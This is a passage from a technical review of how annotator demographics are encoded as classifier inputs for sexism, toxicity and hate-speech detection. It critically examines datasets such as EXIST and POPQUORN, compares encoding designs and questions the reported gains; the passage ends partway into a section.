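# Annotator demographics as inputs to label prediction: gains, limits and the risks of ethnicity and nationality features

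## Why annotators disagree and what the model is asked to predict

Classifiers that detect sexism, toxicity or irony learn from texts labelled by human annotators, who often disagree. Developers have usually settled the disagreement by a vote, keeping only the winning label. A newer line of research, known as perspectivism, keeps every label and tries to predict the disagreement. Some of its models receive the text along with details about the annotator, such as age, gender, ethnicity or nationality, and estimate how a person of that description would label it. How much these details help depends a good deal on the kind of label the model predicts and on how its developers test it.

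One tweet is enough to show the difference between the kinds of label. It urges readers to love and respect women and to treat them like fragile glass. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of EXIST 2023*, offer it as an example of sexism that sounds friendly. They run EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism on social networks, and for each tweet they ask six annotators, a man and a woman from each of three age groups, whether it is sexist. Suppose that all three women answer yes, the youngest man agrees with them, and the two older men answer no. (The votes are invented, the set-up is real.)

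The six answers are the individual labels. The majority label is yes. The soft label is the share of annotators who gave each answer, here 0.67 for yes and 0.33 for no.

Real splits can be wider. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) showed five people a tweet that called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. In the EXIST training data, 856 of the 6,920 tweets, or about one in eight, have no majority label.

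A model can do well on one kind of label and badly on another. If it predicts yes for the fragile-glass tweet with full certainty, it gets the majority label right but misses the soft label by a wide margin. Another model might predict four yeses and two noes but assign the noes to two of the women. Its soft label is perfect because errors about particular people cancel out in the total, even though it gets only two of the six individual labels right.

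*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that scored soft and individual labels separately. On its irony dataset, a team called BoN Appetite came closer to the soft labels than a baseline that always gives the most common answer (a distance of 0.466 against 0.518, where lower is better). But the same team got 41.4% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. Only the winning team beat that baseline on individual labels by a statistically significant margin.

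### Where the disagreement comes from

Demographics are one of several sources of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, sorts the causes into those in the text, the task and the annotator. Short texts lack context, and some can reasonably be read in two ways. Instructions, rating scales and screen layout also affect how people answer.

The EXIST question is an example of a task effect. Annotators must answer yes if a tweet is sexist or if it describes or criticises sexism. A complaint that women still earn 25% less than men therefore counts as a yes. An annotator who forgets the second half of the instruction will answer no, regardless of their views on women.

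Disagreement can come from annotators' group membership, but also from their personality, moral values, carelessness and inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Even a complete description of an annotator will not predict this inconsistency.

### Adding the annotator to the prediction

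An ordinary classifier estimates P(label | text), the probability of a label given the text. A classifier with demographic inputs estimates P(label | text, demographics). The first quantity is an average of the second:

P(label | text) = Σ P(profile | text) × P(label | text, profile)

The sum is over demographic profiles (combinations of recorded attributes), and P(profile | text) is the share of the text's annotators with that profile. With gender as the only attribute, the soft label for the fragile-glass tweet is 0.5 × 1 for the women plus 0.5 × 0.33 for the men, or 0.67.

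A model given only the text must predict the same answer for all six people. Its best prediction is yes, which is right for four of them. A model also given gender can predict yes for the women and no for the men, which is right for five, all but the youngest man. It has to learn this pattern from other tweets, though, so gender helps only if the pattern holds in those tweets too.

Group differences improve the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions only where the majority of some group chooses a different label from the overall majority. If 80% of women and 65% of men call a tweet sexist, the best single guess is yes for both groups. A model that accounts for this difference will give better probabilities, but its predicted labels will be the same.

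### Baselines, splits and shuffles

Researchers measure the gain from demographics against a text-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same labels without information about the annotator. Using the same labels matters because a demographic model trained on all individual labels has more data than a baseline trained on majority labels. Comparing the two would mix the benefit of the extra data with the benefit of the demographics.

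The choice of test data matters at least as much. In an instance split, the test texts are new, but the annotators also appear in training. In an annotator split, the annotators are new as well. LeWiDi-2025 used an instance split, and Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in its test sets had appeared earlier.

Under an instance split, a detailed demographic profile can in effect identify an individual annotator. *Overview of EXIST 2023* counts 725 annotators in the training data, and *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts 266 distinct demographic combinations in the same data, an average of fewer than three people per combination. If a model learned that annotators with a particular combination say yes to nearly everything, it could be learning about only one or two strict people. An annotator ID, a code unique to each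 person, gives the model the same information more directly.

The shuffled control tests for this. Researchers randomly reassign the profiles among the annotators, so that each person has one false profile throughout, and retrain the model. The false profile still works as a tag for the annotator, but it no longer describes that person. If the gain remains after the shuffle, the true values of the attributes did not produce it.

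### How the scores work

F1 for a given label combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 of all labels with equal weight, so a model cannot score well by ignoring a rare label.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

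Mean absolute error suits ratings on a scale. It is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, so an error of 0.5 on a five-point scale means that predictions are off by half a point on average.

For soft labels, researchers measure the distance between the predicted and observed distributions. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps across labels. If a model predicts an even split for the fragile-glass tweet, it is off by 0.17 on yes and 0.17 on no, or about 0.33 in all. The Wasserstein distance, used for ordered scales, also accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

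Scores on different prediction targets are not comparable. A macro F1 of 0.75 on individual labels is a different result from 0.75 on majority labels, because a model that predicts individual labels is also scored on those from annotators who disagreed with the majority.

### Datasets that record who the annotators were

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, which differ in how many people label each text and how many texts each person labels. The more texts a person labels, the better a model can learn how that person labels.

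EXIST recruited its annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2024) reused the tweets in *Overview of EXIST 2024* and added the annotators' education, ethnicity and country of residence. The organisers had balanced the pool only by gender and age, so they did not control the mix of ethnicities and countries (*What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026). The annotators worked in fixed groups of six, and each group labelled about 57 tweets that no other group saw (*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell a strict annotator from one whose batch contained more sexist tweets.

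Kumar and colleagues recruited far more people and collected less data from each, with every participant rating 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They oversampled comments that pilot raters had disagreed on, so their finding that 85% of comments drew some disagreement is a poor guide to how often people would disagree about ordinary online comments.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus (Sachdeva et al., 2022) combines annotators' answers to ten questions about each comment into one continuous score. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, whose annotators match the US population by sex, age and race. The dataset contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people across four tasks, two of which are subjective: rating offensiveness and rating politeness.

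*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. In the smaller of its two parts, every annotator rated all 350 conversations, which allows the cleanest comparison between groups, though on a small number of texts. MultiPICo, the irony dataset in LeWiDi-2025, covers nine languages and has roughly 190 labels per annotator, enough for a model to learn a good deal about each annotator.

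| Dataset and task | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text | Recorded attributes | Origin of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST 2023/2024, sexism | 10,034 tweets, English and Spanish | 1,065 | 6 | gender, age, education, ethnicity, country | Prolific, up to 45 countries |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 5 | gender, age, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ status, education, religion, politics, parenthood | Mechanical Turk, US |
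| Measuring Hate Speech (public release) | 39,565 comments | 7,912 | about 3.4 | gender, age, race, education, income, religion, sexual orientation, politics | Mechanical Turk, US |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 8.7 | gender, age, race, education, occupation | Prolific, US |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 6.7 | as above | Prolific, US |
| DICES-990, chatbot safety | 990 conversations | 173 | 60–70 | country, gender, age, ethnicity, education | US and India |
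| DICES-350, chatbot safety | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 123 (104) | gender, age, ethnicity | US |
| MultiPICo, irony | 18,778 post–reply pairs | 506 | about 5 | gender, age, ethnicity, nationality, student and employment status | crowd workers, nine languages |

### Do groups label differently on average?

Judgments of toxicity and offensiveness vary with annotators' demographics. The evidence comes largely from work from 2021 to 2023. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each attribute changes the odds that a person calls a random comment toxic, holding the others constant. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds by 1.64, and regarding religion as very important multiplied them by 1.84. Belonging to an ethnic minority had a much smaller effect (1.13), and gender had no significant effect.

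If someone would otherwise flag 30% of comments, multiplying their odds of flagging by 1.64 raises that share to about 41%, and multiplying them by 1.13 raises it to about 33%. Both shares are below half, so the best guess for that person on a typical comment is still "not toxic".

According to Aroyo and colleagues, a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ annotators rated toxicity significantly differently from people who identified with neither group. Sap and colleagues, also in 2022, linked toxicity ratings to annotators' political and racial attitudes, which may well correlate with demographics but are not themselves demographic characteristics.

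Pei and Jurgens found that, on a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or by education. Politeness ratings did differ significantly by education, with college graduates rating emails 0.15 points less polite than people with a high school degree did.

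These gaps are modest, and their significance is probably overstated. The regression has a term for each comment but none for each annotator, although each annotator rated 50 comments. It therefore treats 50 ratings by one unusually strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

Pei and Jurgens also found that White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the scores in an older dataset of the same comments, while Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at only about 0.4. They suspect that mostly White annotators produced the older scores. They may be right, but the gap may also reflect sample size. A sample that mirrors the US population has far fewer Black and Asian annotators than White ones, so their averages rest on fewer ratings and are noisier, which lowers the correlation.

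Biester and colleagues (2022) studied annotator gender across several language tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite this work as evidence that demographic attributes do not consistently explain how annotators answer on less socially charged tasks, such as word similarity, sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Xu and Jurgens conclude that identity effects depend on the task, and they describe the evidence on the benefits of demographic inputs as mixed. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, inferring what an individual does from the average of the individual's group. That mistake would be easy to make with the EXIST data, because individual annotators differ widely. Among the 348 English-language annotators, the share of tweets that a person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. Some of that spread must come from the different batches of tweets, but agreement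 with the majority, which compares each annotator with people who read the same tweets, also ranged from 43.5% to 100%.

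## How age, gender, ethnicity and nationality become model inputs

A classifier computes with numbers, so developers have to encode an annotator's profile as numbers. Some encodings let the model learn only that a group is stricter or more lenient overall, while others also let it learn that a group reacts differently to particular content.

Tahaei and Bergler (2024), in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, tried several ways of encoding annotator demographics on the EXIST tweets. In one example, the annotator is a Hispanic or Latino woman aged 18 to 22 with a bachelor's degree, and the tweet complains that, as usual, the woman was the one who gave up her job for the family.

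Most of these classifiers use a pretrained encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The encoder splits the tweet into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector, typically a list of 768 numbers. Its attention layers then update each token's vector using the others. A final layer turns a vector for the whole tweet, h, into a score called a logit, and the logistic function converts the logit into a probability, with a logit of 0 giving 0.5.

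### Words appended to the text

The simplest method is to add the annotator's profile after the tweet. Tahaei and Bergler first used the dataset's own strings, such as "F" and "18-22", but the model did better when they wrote "female" and "GenX" instead. "GenX" is an odd choice because people of that age belong to Generation Z. The model may have used it as an arbitrary tag for the age group, or "female" may have produced the whole improvement. Tahaei and Bergler changed both strings at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

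Other methods describe the annotator in a full sentence. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) compares a template ("Age: 36, Color: white, Gender: women") with a sentence that describes the same person. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) combines a sentence with the annotator's survey answers and past ratings, with separator tokens between the parts. In that format, a profile would read roughly, "The reader is an 18-22 year old Hispanic or Latino female who has a bachelor's degree."

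This method trains the model's existing weights and adds no new ones. Because the attention layers connect "female" with "quitting her job", the model can in principle learn how annotators with a given attribute react to specific content. It can also learn the effects of specific combinations of attributes.

Pretraining gives the encoder vectors for the words of a rare value such as "Middle Eastern", even if no Middle Eastern annotator appears in the annotated training data. Its prediction for such an annotator then depends on how people write about the group, with no evidence of how its members label tweets.

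Words added to a text to describe its annotator need to mean something. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) appended the annotator's ID, which has no meaning of its own, and accuracy fell. On one hate speech dataset, it dropped from 75.1% to 64.8% for one of the encoders they tested.

### Special tokens

Developers can instead add new tokens to the encoder's vocabulary, one for each attribute value. The tweet in the example would then begin with four of these tokens. Each has its own vector of 768 numbers, which usually starts out random and is learned only from the training labels.

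Tahaei and Bergler tried a milder version that kept the words but enclosed each one in a pair of new tags identifying the attribute. This did worse than both plain words and words divided by the encoder's pretrained separator token.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, suggest that written descriptions of annotators have an advantage over special tokens because the model can reuse what it learned in pretraining. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, special tokens lowered the AUC of one encoder by 0.002 and raised that of another by 0.024. Written descriptions raised the AUC of two fine-tuned language models by 0.075 and 0.024.

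The explanation is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. With text alone, the language models scored 0.61 and 0.66 and the encoders about 0.72, so the language models had more room to improve. Even with demographics, they stayed below the encoders' text-only scores.

A token for a rare value gets few updates during training and may stay close to its random starting point. A token for a value absent from the training data gets no updates, so it adds noise to the prediction. Merging small groups into an "other" token avoids this, but the model then treats quite different people as one group.

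### Integer codes and the false order of ethnicity

Tahaei and Bergler's integer version encodes the profile as 0, 1, 3, 1, which stands for female, aged 18 to 22, Hispanic or Latino, and bachelor's degree. This code is confusing as part of the text because the token "1" refers to an age group in one position and a degree in another.

If the codes enter the model as numbers, the model multiplies each code by a weight and so treats it as a quantity. In the example, Hispanic or Latino is coded as 3. Suppose that Asian is 2, White is 4, and the model learns a weight of 0.2 for ethnicity. It then adds 0.4 to the logit for Asian annotators, 0.6 for Hispanic or Latino annotators and 0.8 for White annotators.

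Whatever the weight, the effect for Hispanic annotators has to lie exactly halfway between the effects for Asian and White annotators. If Hispanic annotators are stricter than both, no weight can represent that. Renumbering the categories would also change the predictions, even though the annotators are the same.

How much it matters that categories are coded as numbers depends on the attribute. A gender variable with two values has only one difference to represent, so coding it as 0 and 1 loses nothing. Age groups have a real order, but the codes 1, 2 and 3 imply that the step from 18–22 to 23–45 matters as much as the step from 23–45 to 46 and over. Ethnicity and nationality have no order. If countries were numbered alphabetically, Chile would come next to China, and the model would have to give them similar effects.

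Extra layers can partly undo the false order that integer codes create. One unit might switch on for codes above 2.5 and another for codes above 3.5, which together would single out code 3. But the model has to learn these thresholds from data, and small groups provide few examples. Tahaei and Bergler found that integer codes for ethnicity and education did not improve performance, and they left those results out.

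The problem is worse for an unseen category. If its code were 9, the model above would add 1.8 to the logit, more than it adds for any group in the training data, only because of the category's place in the list.

### One-hot vectors and learned embeddings

A one-hot vector removes the order by giving each value its own place. Gender becomes (1, 0) for the woman in the example, and age becomes (1, 0, 0). Ethnicity becomes a list of eight numbers with a single 1 in the place for Hispanic or Latino. Education adds five places, one for each level, so her full profile vector has 18 places, four of which contain a 1.

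Each place has its own weight, so the effect for Hispanic annotators no longer depends on the effects for other groups. The weight for a rare value is learned from only a handful of people, so one strict annotator can change it a lot. If a value never appears in training, its place is always 0 and its weight is never updated.

A learned embedding replaces each 1 in a one-hot vector with a vector from a table that is adjusted during training. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix selects one row of the matrix, so an embedding is mathematically the same as a one-hot vector followed by a linear layer. Embeddings are useful because groups that label similarly can end up with similar vectors, which later layers can combine with the text. Rare and unseen values cause the same problem here as they do with special tokens.

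In one of their models, Cai and Zafarani average the embeddings of all the annotator's attributes and join the result to the text vector. Averaging keeps the input small but dilutes each attribute. Gender contributes a quarter of the average when there are four attributes, but only an eighth when there are eight. They describe the method as deliberately simple and say that stronger encoders may yield larger gains.

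Comparisons of these options do not produce a clear winner. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, predicted individual labels from a one-hot profile, from a profile run through a pretrained text encoder, and from a learned projection of the one-hot profile. The F1 scores for hate speech were 0.687, 0.699 and 0.681. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For toxicity, the scores were 0.616, 0.628 and 0.634. When they switched to BERT as the encoder, the one-hot profile did better than the encoded one. (Their full method also uses contrastive learning, which moves the profiles of annotators who agree closer together.)

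Tahaei and Bergler saw a somewhat larger difference on EXIST. Adding demographics to the text as words gave an F1 of 0.83 on majority labels, compared with 0.80 for feeding them to the classifier as one-hot vectors.

### Additive and interactive models

Joining the profile vector to the text vector does not by itself let a group react differently to particular content. If only a linear layer follows, the model computes

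logit = w·h + v·d

where h is the text vector, d is the profile vector, and w and v are learned weights. The text contributes w·h and the profile contributes v·d, whatever the text says. This model is additive.

Suppose the tweet contributes 0.2 to the logit, which gives a probability of 0.55 that the annotator calls it sexist. If the model has learned a shift of 0.5 for women, the logit for the woman in the example rises to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67. The model adds the same shift to the logit for every tweet, but the probability changes less where the logistic function is flatter. For a harmless tweet with a logit of −3, the probability rises only from 0.05 to 0.08.

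An additive model therefore ranks texts in the same order for everyone. If it predicts that men find one tweet more sexist than another, it must predict the same for women. It can represent a group that rates every text as more sexist than other groups do, but not one that is stricter than others about condescending praise and more tolerant of crude jokes.

For that, the model needs a term that depends on the text and the profile together:

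logit = w·h + v·d + hᵀMd

M is a table with one weight for each pair of text feature and profile value. If gender is the only attribute, M has one column for each gender, and the formula becomes (w + m)·h + v, where m is the column for the annotator's gender and v is now a single number, the shift for that gender. In effect, each group has its own weights on the text features.

Suppose the tweet about the woman's job and the fragile-glass tweet both have a text logit of 0.2, but the logit for women is 0.2 on the first and 1.2 on the second. An interactive model can predict probabilities of 0.55 and 0.77 for women. An additive model has to apply the same shift to both tweets, so it fits the average shift of 0.5 and predicts 0.67 for both.

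*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judgment as a baseline for the text, plus a demographic deviation that depends on both the text and the annotator's profile, plus an individual remainder that demographics cannot explain. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that most people will find a text inoffensive but that a Japanese annotator will object, because the topic is historically sensitive in Japan. A model that adds a fixed adjustment for nationality could predict this only by treating Japanese annotators as stricter about every text.

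Whether a model is additive depends on its layers as well as its encoding. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) adds an annotator vector f to the text vector h. With a single linear layer of weights w on top, the result is w·(h + f) = w·h + w·f, so f again shifts the score by a fixed amount. A nonlinear hidden layer allows interactions, because the text and the profile can jointly determine whether a unit switches on.

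Other models multiply the annotator and text representations directly. Deng and colleagues give each annotator a vector and scale it by a weight computed from both the text and the annotator, so the vector's influence varies between tweets. This adds less than 1% to the model's size. *Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) introduces DiADEM, which both joins and multiplies the profile and text vectors.

The most explicit version is in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), whose classifier has a separate weight for every pair of word and demographic category. The word "woman" can then count for more when the annotator is female. These weights are easy to inspect, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues compare them between groups to see whether, for example, liberals and conservatives respond to the same words. The drawback is that many pairs are rare. If only one Middle Eastern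 annotator has labelled a tweet containing "welfare", the weight for that pair is estimated from a single label.

Even a model that can represent interactions may not learn them. Wang and colleagues found that language models given a profile rarely predicted useful deviations from the baseline. They did better when the prompt or training format required them to reason first about how the text might affect someone with that profile.

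### Attention queries built from the profile

A profile can also determine which words the model weights most heavily. *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2025) presents a network called AWAN that turns the profile into a query vector and each token into a key vector. Each token's score is the product of its key vector and the query vector. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average of the token vectors.

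The weights might be highest on "quitting her job" for the young woman in the example and on "as usual" for an older man. The tweet's text vector therefore differs by annotator, which makes the design interactive.

However, AWAN computes its queries from integer codes for gender, age and ethnicity, so the false order returns. Each token's score changes in equal steps with the ethnicity code. If moving from code 2 to code 3 doubles the weight of "quitting" relative to "usual", moving from code 3 to code 4 must double it again. The same progression extends to codes not seen in training. One-hot inputs would remove this constraint, but the query weights for an unseen value would remain untrained.

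### Separate layers for each group

Another option, which Orlikowski and colleagues tested in 2023, is to give each group its own layer on top of a shared encoder. The annotator's profile then selects the layer instead of serving as an input in the usual sense, so a tweet passes through the women's layer when the annotator is a woman. Because each layer has its own weights on the text, the model can predict quite different reactions to the same content for different groups.

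The drawback is that each layer learns only from its own group's labels, so the layer for a rare group is poorly trained. An unseen group has no layer, so developers need a fallback such as the average of the existing layers. Zhang and Çöltekin describe an extreme version with one layer per annotator. Their datasets contain over 2,000 annotators, many with 20 or fewer training labels. On hate speech, this design reached an F1 of 0.608, well below the one-hot profile's 0.687.

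The shortage becomes worse when the layers depend on two things at once. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) want predictions to depend on both the annotator's ethnicity and the ethnic group a post targets. Four groups on each side would require 16 layers, one for each pair. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, White annotators judging posts about Black people account for 36.6% of cases, while Latino annotators judging posts about Latinos account for 1.4%. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because their pairs were too sparse.

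They use four layers for annotator groups and four for target groups, then add the outputs. The number of layers therefore grows with the sum of the two group counts instead of their product. They call the design additive, but it allows interactions with the text. If each layer is linear, the model learns one set of word weights for Latino annotators and another for posts about Latinos. It cannot learn a separate set that applies only when Latino annotators judge posts about Latinos, although that pair can still have its own constant shift.

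In the test, the smaller model had 18% fewer trainable parameters than the larger one (626,133 versus 763,653). This figure is a poor guide to how the designs compare with more groups, because the larger model had four branches instead of 16.

Gupta and colleagues relate their model to one from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the properties of test questions and test takers together. That model has terms for an annotator's general severity, for the annotator's reaction to posts about a particular group, and for each pair of annotator identity and target identity. In this limited form of interaction, the reaction depends on whom the text targets rather than on every word in it, so the model has far fewer weights to estimate.

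### Combinations of attributes

Attributes can interact with each other as well as with the text. A linear model with a one-hot profile treats the effect of being a young Hispanic woman as the sum of three separate effects. If young Hispanic women label differently from what that sum predicts, the model needs an extra weight for the combination.

The number of demographic combinations grows much faster than the number of individual values. Two genders, three age groups, eight ethnicities and five levels of education make 18 values but 240 combinations. Adding 45 countries brings the totals to 63 values and 10,800 combinations. The 725 annotators in the EXIST training data can cover at most 7% of those combinations.

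The table shows how many new weights each design needs for a yes-or-no prediction with vectors of 768 numbers. It excludes layers whose size does not depend on the attributes.

| Design | New weights, four attributes | New weights with country added | Can a combination have its own effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 0 | 0 | yes, through the encoder |
| Special tokens | 13,824 | 48,384 | yes, through the encoder |
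| Integer codes, linear layer | 4 | 5 | no |
| One-hot profile, linear layer | 18 | 63 | no |
| Learned embeddings | 13,824 | 48,384 | only with a nonlinear layer |
| Attention queries from a one-hot profile | 13,824 | 48,384 | to a limited extent |
| One layer per value, outputs added | 13,824 | 48,384 | no |
| One layer per combination | 184,320 | 8,294,400 | yes |

Words and special tokens avoid the rapid growth in weights, but with any design the model still has to learn how, for example, young Hispanic women label from the few in the training data. Even the large toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues has fewer than seven annotators per demographic combination, across 2,535 combinations.

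Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, try a compromise between one shared network and many separate layers. They argue that group-specific layers treat each attribute separately and so struggle to learn how attributes combine. Their model has about as many small networks, called experts, as there are demographic groups. A gate scores the experts using the text, the annotator and the demographic profile together, and the two or three highest-scoring experts make the prediction.

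The model does not assign experts to demographic groups in advance. Young Hispanic women might share one expert with young White women for some tweets and another with older Hispanic women for others. A rare combination of demographics can therefore benefit from what an expert has learned from larger groups, but only if the gate selects a suitable expert, and the gate has to learn how to do so from the same sparse data.

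## Reported gains in detecting sexism, toxicity and hate speech

Studies that add annotator demographics to a detector of sexism, toxicity or hate speech usually report better scores than their baselines. The main gains in F1 range from 0.03 to 0.31. In nearly every case, though, the model with demographics also differs from the baseline in some other way, such as its training labels, number of training steps or loss function. These differences may account for much of the gain.

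### Jury learning and individual annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early model of this kind. A toxicity classifier trained on majority labels learns the views of the largest group. This model instead lets a moderator choose whose views count by specifying a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American or Pacific Islander jurors. The software draws matching annotators from the training data, predicts how each would rate a comment and combines the ratings. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median result, so one unusual jury has little influence.

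Each juror is a particular person who labelled comments for the training set. The network's inputs are the text, a vector unique to the annotator, and vectors for the annotator's demographic groups. According to Xu and colleagues, the network joins these inputs and passes them through layers borrowed from recommender systems. The task resembles predicting how a user will rate a film that nobody has rated yet.

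The model predicted individual ratings on the five-point toxicity scale in the dataset by Kumar and colleagues with a mean absolute error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a state-of-the-art classifier trained on aggregated labels.

A large gap is expected when one model predicts a single rating per comment and the other predicts a rating for each person. Five people rated the "weirdo making memes" tweet 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A classifier that predicted their mean rating of 1.8 would still miss each person's rating by an average of 1.04 points.

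A model needs information about the annotators to do better. Jury learning uses both demographics and a vector for each annotator, and the vector alone can capture how strict a person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply shifting a toxicity classifier's scores up or down for each annotator made it far more accurate for individuals. The drop from 1.05 to 0.62 is therefore good evidence for modelling individuals but weak evidence for demographic inputs. It also applies only to people in the training data, because the model predicts how those same people would rate new comments.

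Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals because they did not want to present any group as having a single opinion. Demographics therefore serve largely to select the jurors.

The model also predicted a comment's average rating more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with the baseline's 0.41. The researchers credit this to modelling each person whose rating goes into the average. With five raters, replacing a lenient person with someone two points stricter raises the average by 0.4, about the size of the baseline's error, and a text-only classifier cannot anticipate that change.

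Eighteen moderators of online communities then composed their own juries. These juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments. That percentage measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new classifications are more accurate, because the moderators had changed whose opinion counts as correct. The non-binary jurors also come from a small pool, so many juries must rely on the same people.

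### Majority labels on EXIST

Tahaei and Bergler tested demographic inputs on two EXIST tasks in 2024. One was to decide whether a tweet is sexist. The other was to identify the author's intention (whether the tweet is itself sexist, reports a sexist experience or condemns sexism).

| Input | Sexism, F1 | Intention, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Text, with four attributes as one-hot vectors | 0.80 | 0.50 |
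| Text, with age and gender as words | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Text, with age, gender, education and ethnicity as words | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| As above, plus the annotator's own labels | 0.84 | 0.59 |

They conclude that demographic information improves detection of both sexism and intention. Gains of 0.05 and 0.07 would be useful if the demographics had produced them.

The training target makes this doubtful. Each training example contained one annotator's profile, but the model learned to predict the majority label, and its F1 score was calculated against that label. If the fragile-glass tweet were paired with the profile of one of the older men who answered no, the correct output would still be yes, the majority label.

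Once the model has a tweet's text, the annotator's age and gender add no information about its majority label. Every EXIST tweet has one annotator from each of the six combinations of gender and age group, so it appears once as "female, 18–22", once as "male, 46+" and so on, always with the same label. Yet F1 for sexism rose from 0.78 to 0.81 when age and gender were the only attributes used, so something else must have produced that part of the gain.

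Education and ethnicity could help a little, because the organisers did not balance them. Across the dataset, multiracial annotators called 54% of tweets sexist and Black annotators 41%. Suppose a tweet is so ambiguous that five of its six annotators are each equally likely to answer yes or no, and the sixth answers yes at their group's rate. Leaving out ties, the chance of a yes majority would be 52% with a multiracial sixth annotator and 46% with a Black one. The difference would be smaller on clearer tweets.

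The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. In that experiment, the input included the annotator's actual label during both training and testing, but this raised F1 for sexism by only 0.01. The actual label is much stronger evidence of the majority label than a profile that only helps predict the annotator's label, so it would be strange if the profile raised F1 by 0.05.

This variant is also unusable in practice, because a new tweet has no labels yet. Its score is unimpressive too, since repeating the annotator's own label would match the majority 84% of the time. That figure follows from the counts that Tahaei and Bergler published in 2025 for the same evaluation data, in which 366 tweets have unanimous labels, 260 have one dissenter and 308 have two.

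The demographic models differed from the text-only model in more than demographics. The text-only model used the original tweets. For the demographic models, Tahaei and Bergler replaced links and user names with special tokens, added emoji embeddings and marked each tweet as English or Spanish. Annotators labelled 49% of Spanish tweets as sexist and 41% of English ones, so the language marker alone may improve predictions. Tahaei and Bergler describe a text-only model with the same preprocessing but give no score for it.

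The demographic models also trained on six copies of each tweet, one per annotator. Without tied tweets, the training set has 6,064 tweets. In eight passes through the data, one example at a time, the text-only model receives about 49,000 updates and the demographic models about 291,000. Extra training does not always help, but a difference this large needs a control, such as training on six copies of each preprocessed tweet without the profiles.

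The gain in the intention results is harder to attribute to other changes. The score stayed at 0.48 with preprocessing, copying, age and gender, and rose to 0.55 only after education and ethnicity were added. Those two attributes may help predict how a group of six will interpret a tweet. But the paper gives one score per model and doesn't report variation between repeated runs, and a macro F1 over three categories is sensitive to the rarest one.

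All scores come from the official development set, because the test labels were not public. Tahaei and Bergler tried at least six ways of writing the profile and reported the best ones on that same set, which tends to inflate the scores. The improvement from 0.81 to 0.83 for sexism is about 19 of 934 tweets.

Probably none of the development set's annotators appear in the training data, which makes it a demanding test in one respect. The 725 people in the training data contributed 41,520 labels, or about 57 each. A full batch is 57 labels, so they can have few left for other sets. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from recognising particular annotators.

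### Individual labels and the missing gain

In 2025 Tahaei and Bergler ran a better-controlled experiment on the same data. They trained AWAN, the network that turns profiles into attention queries, to predict individual labels from gender, age and ethnicity. They then scored it against the individual labels and against the majority label.

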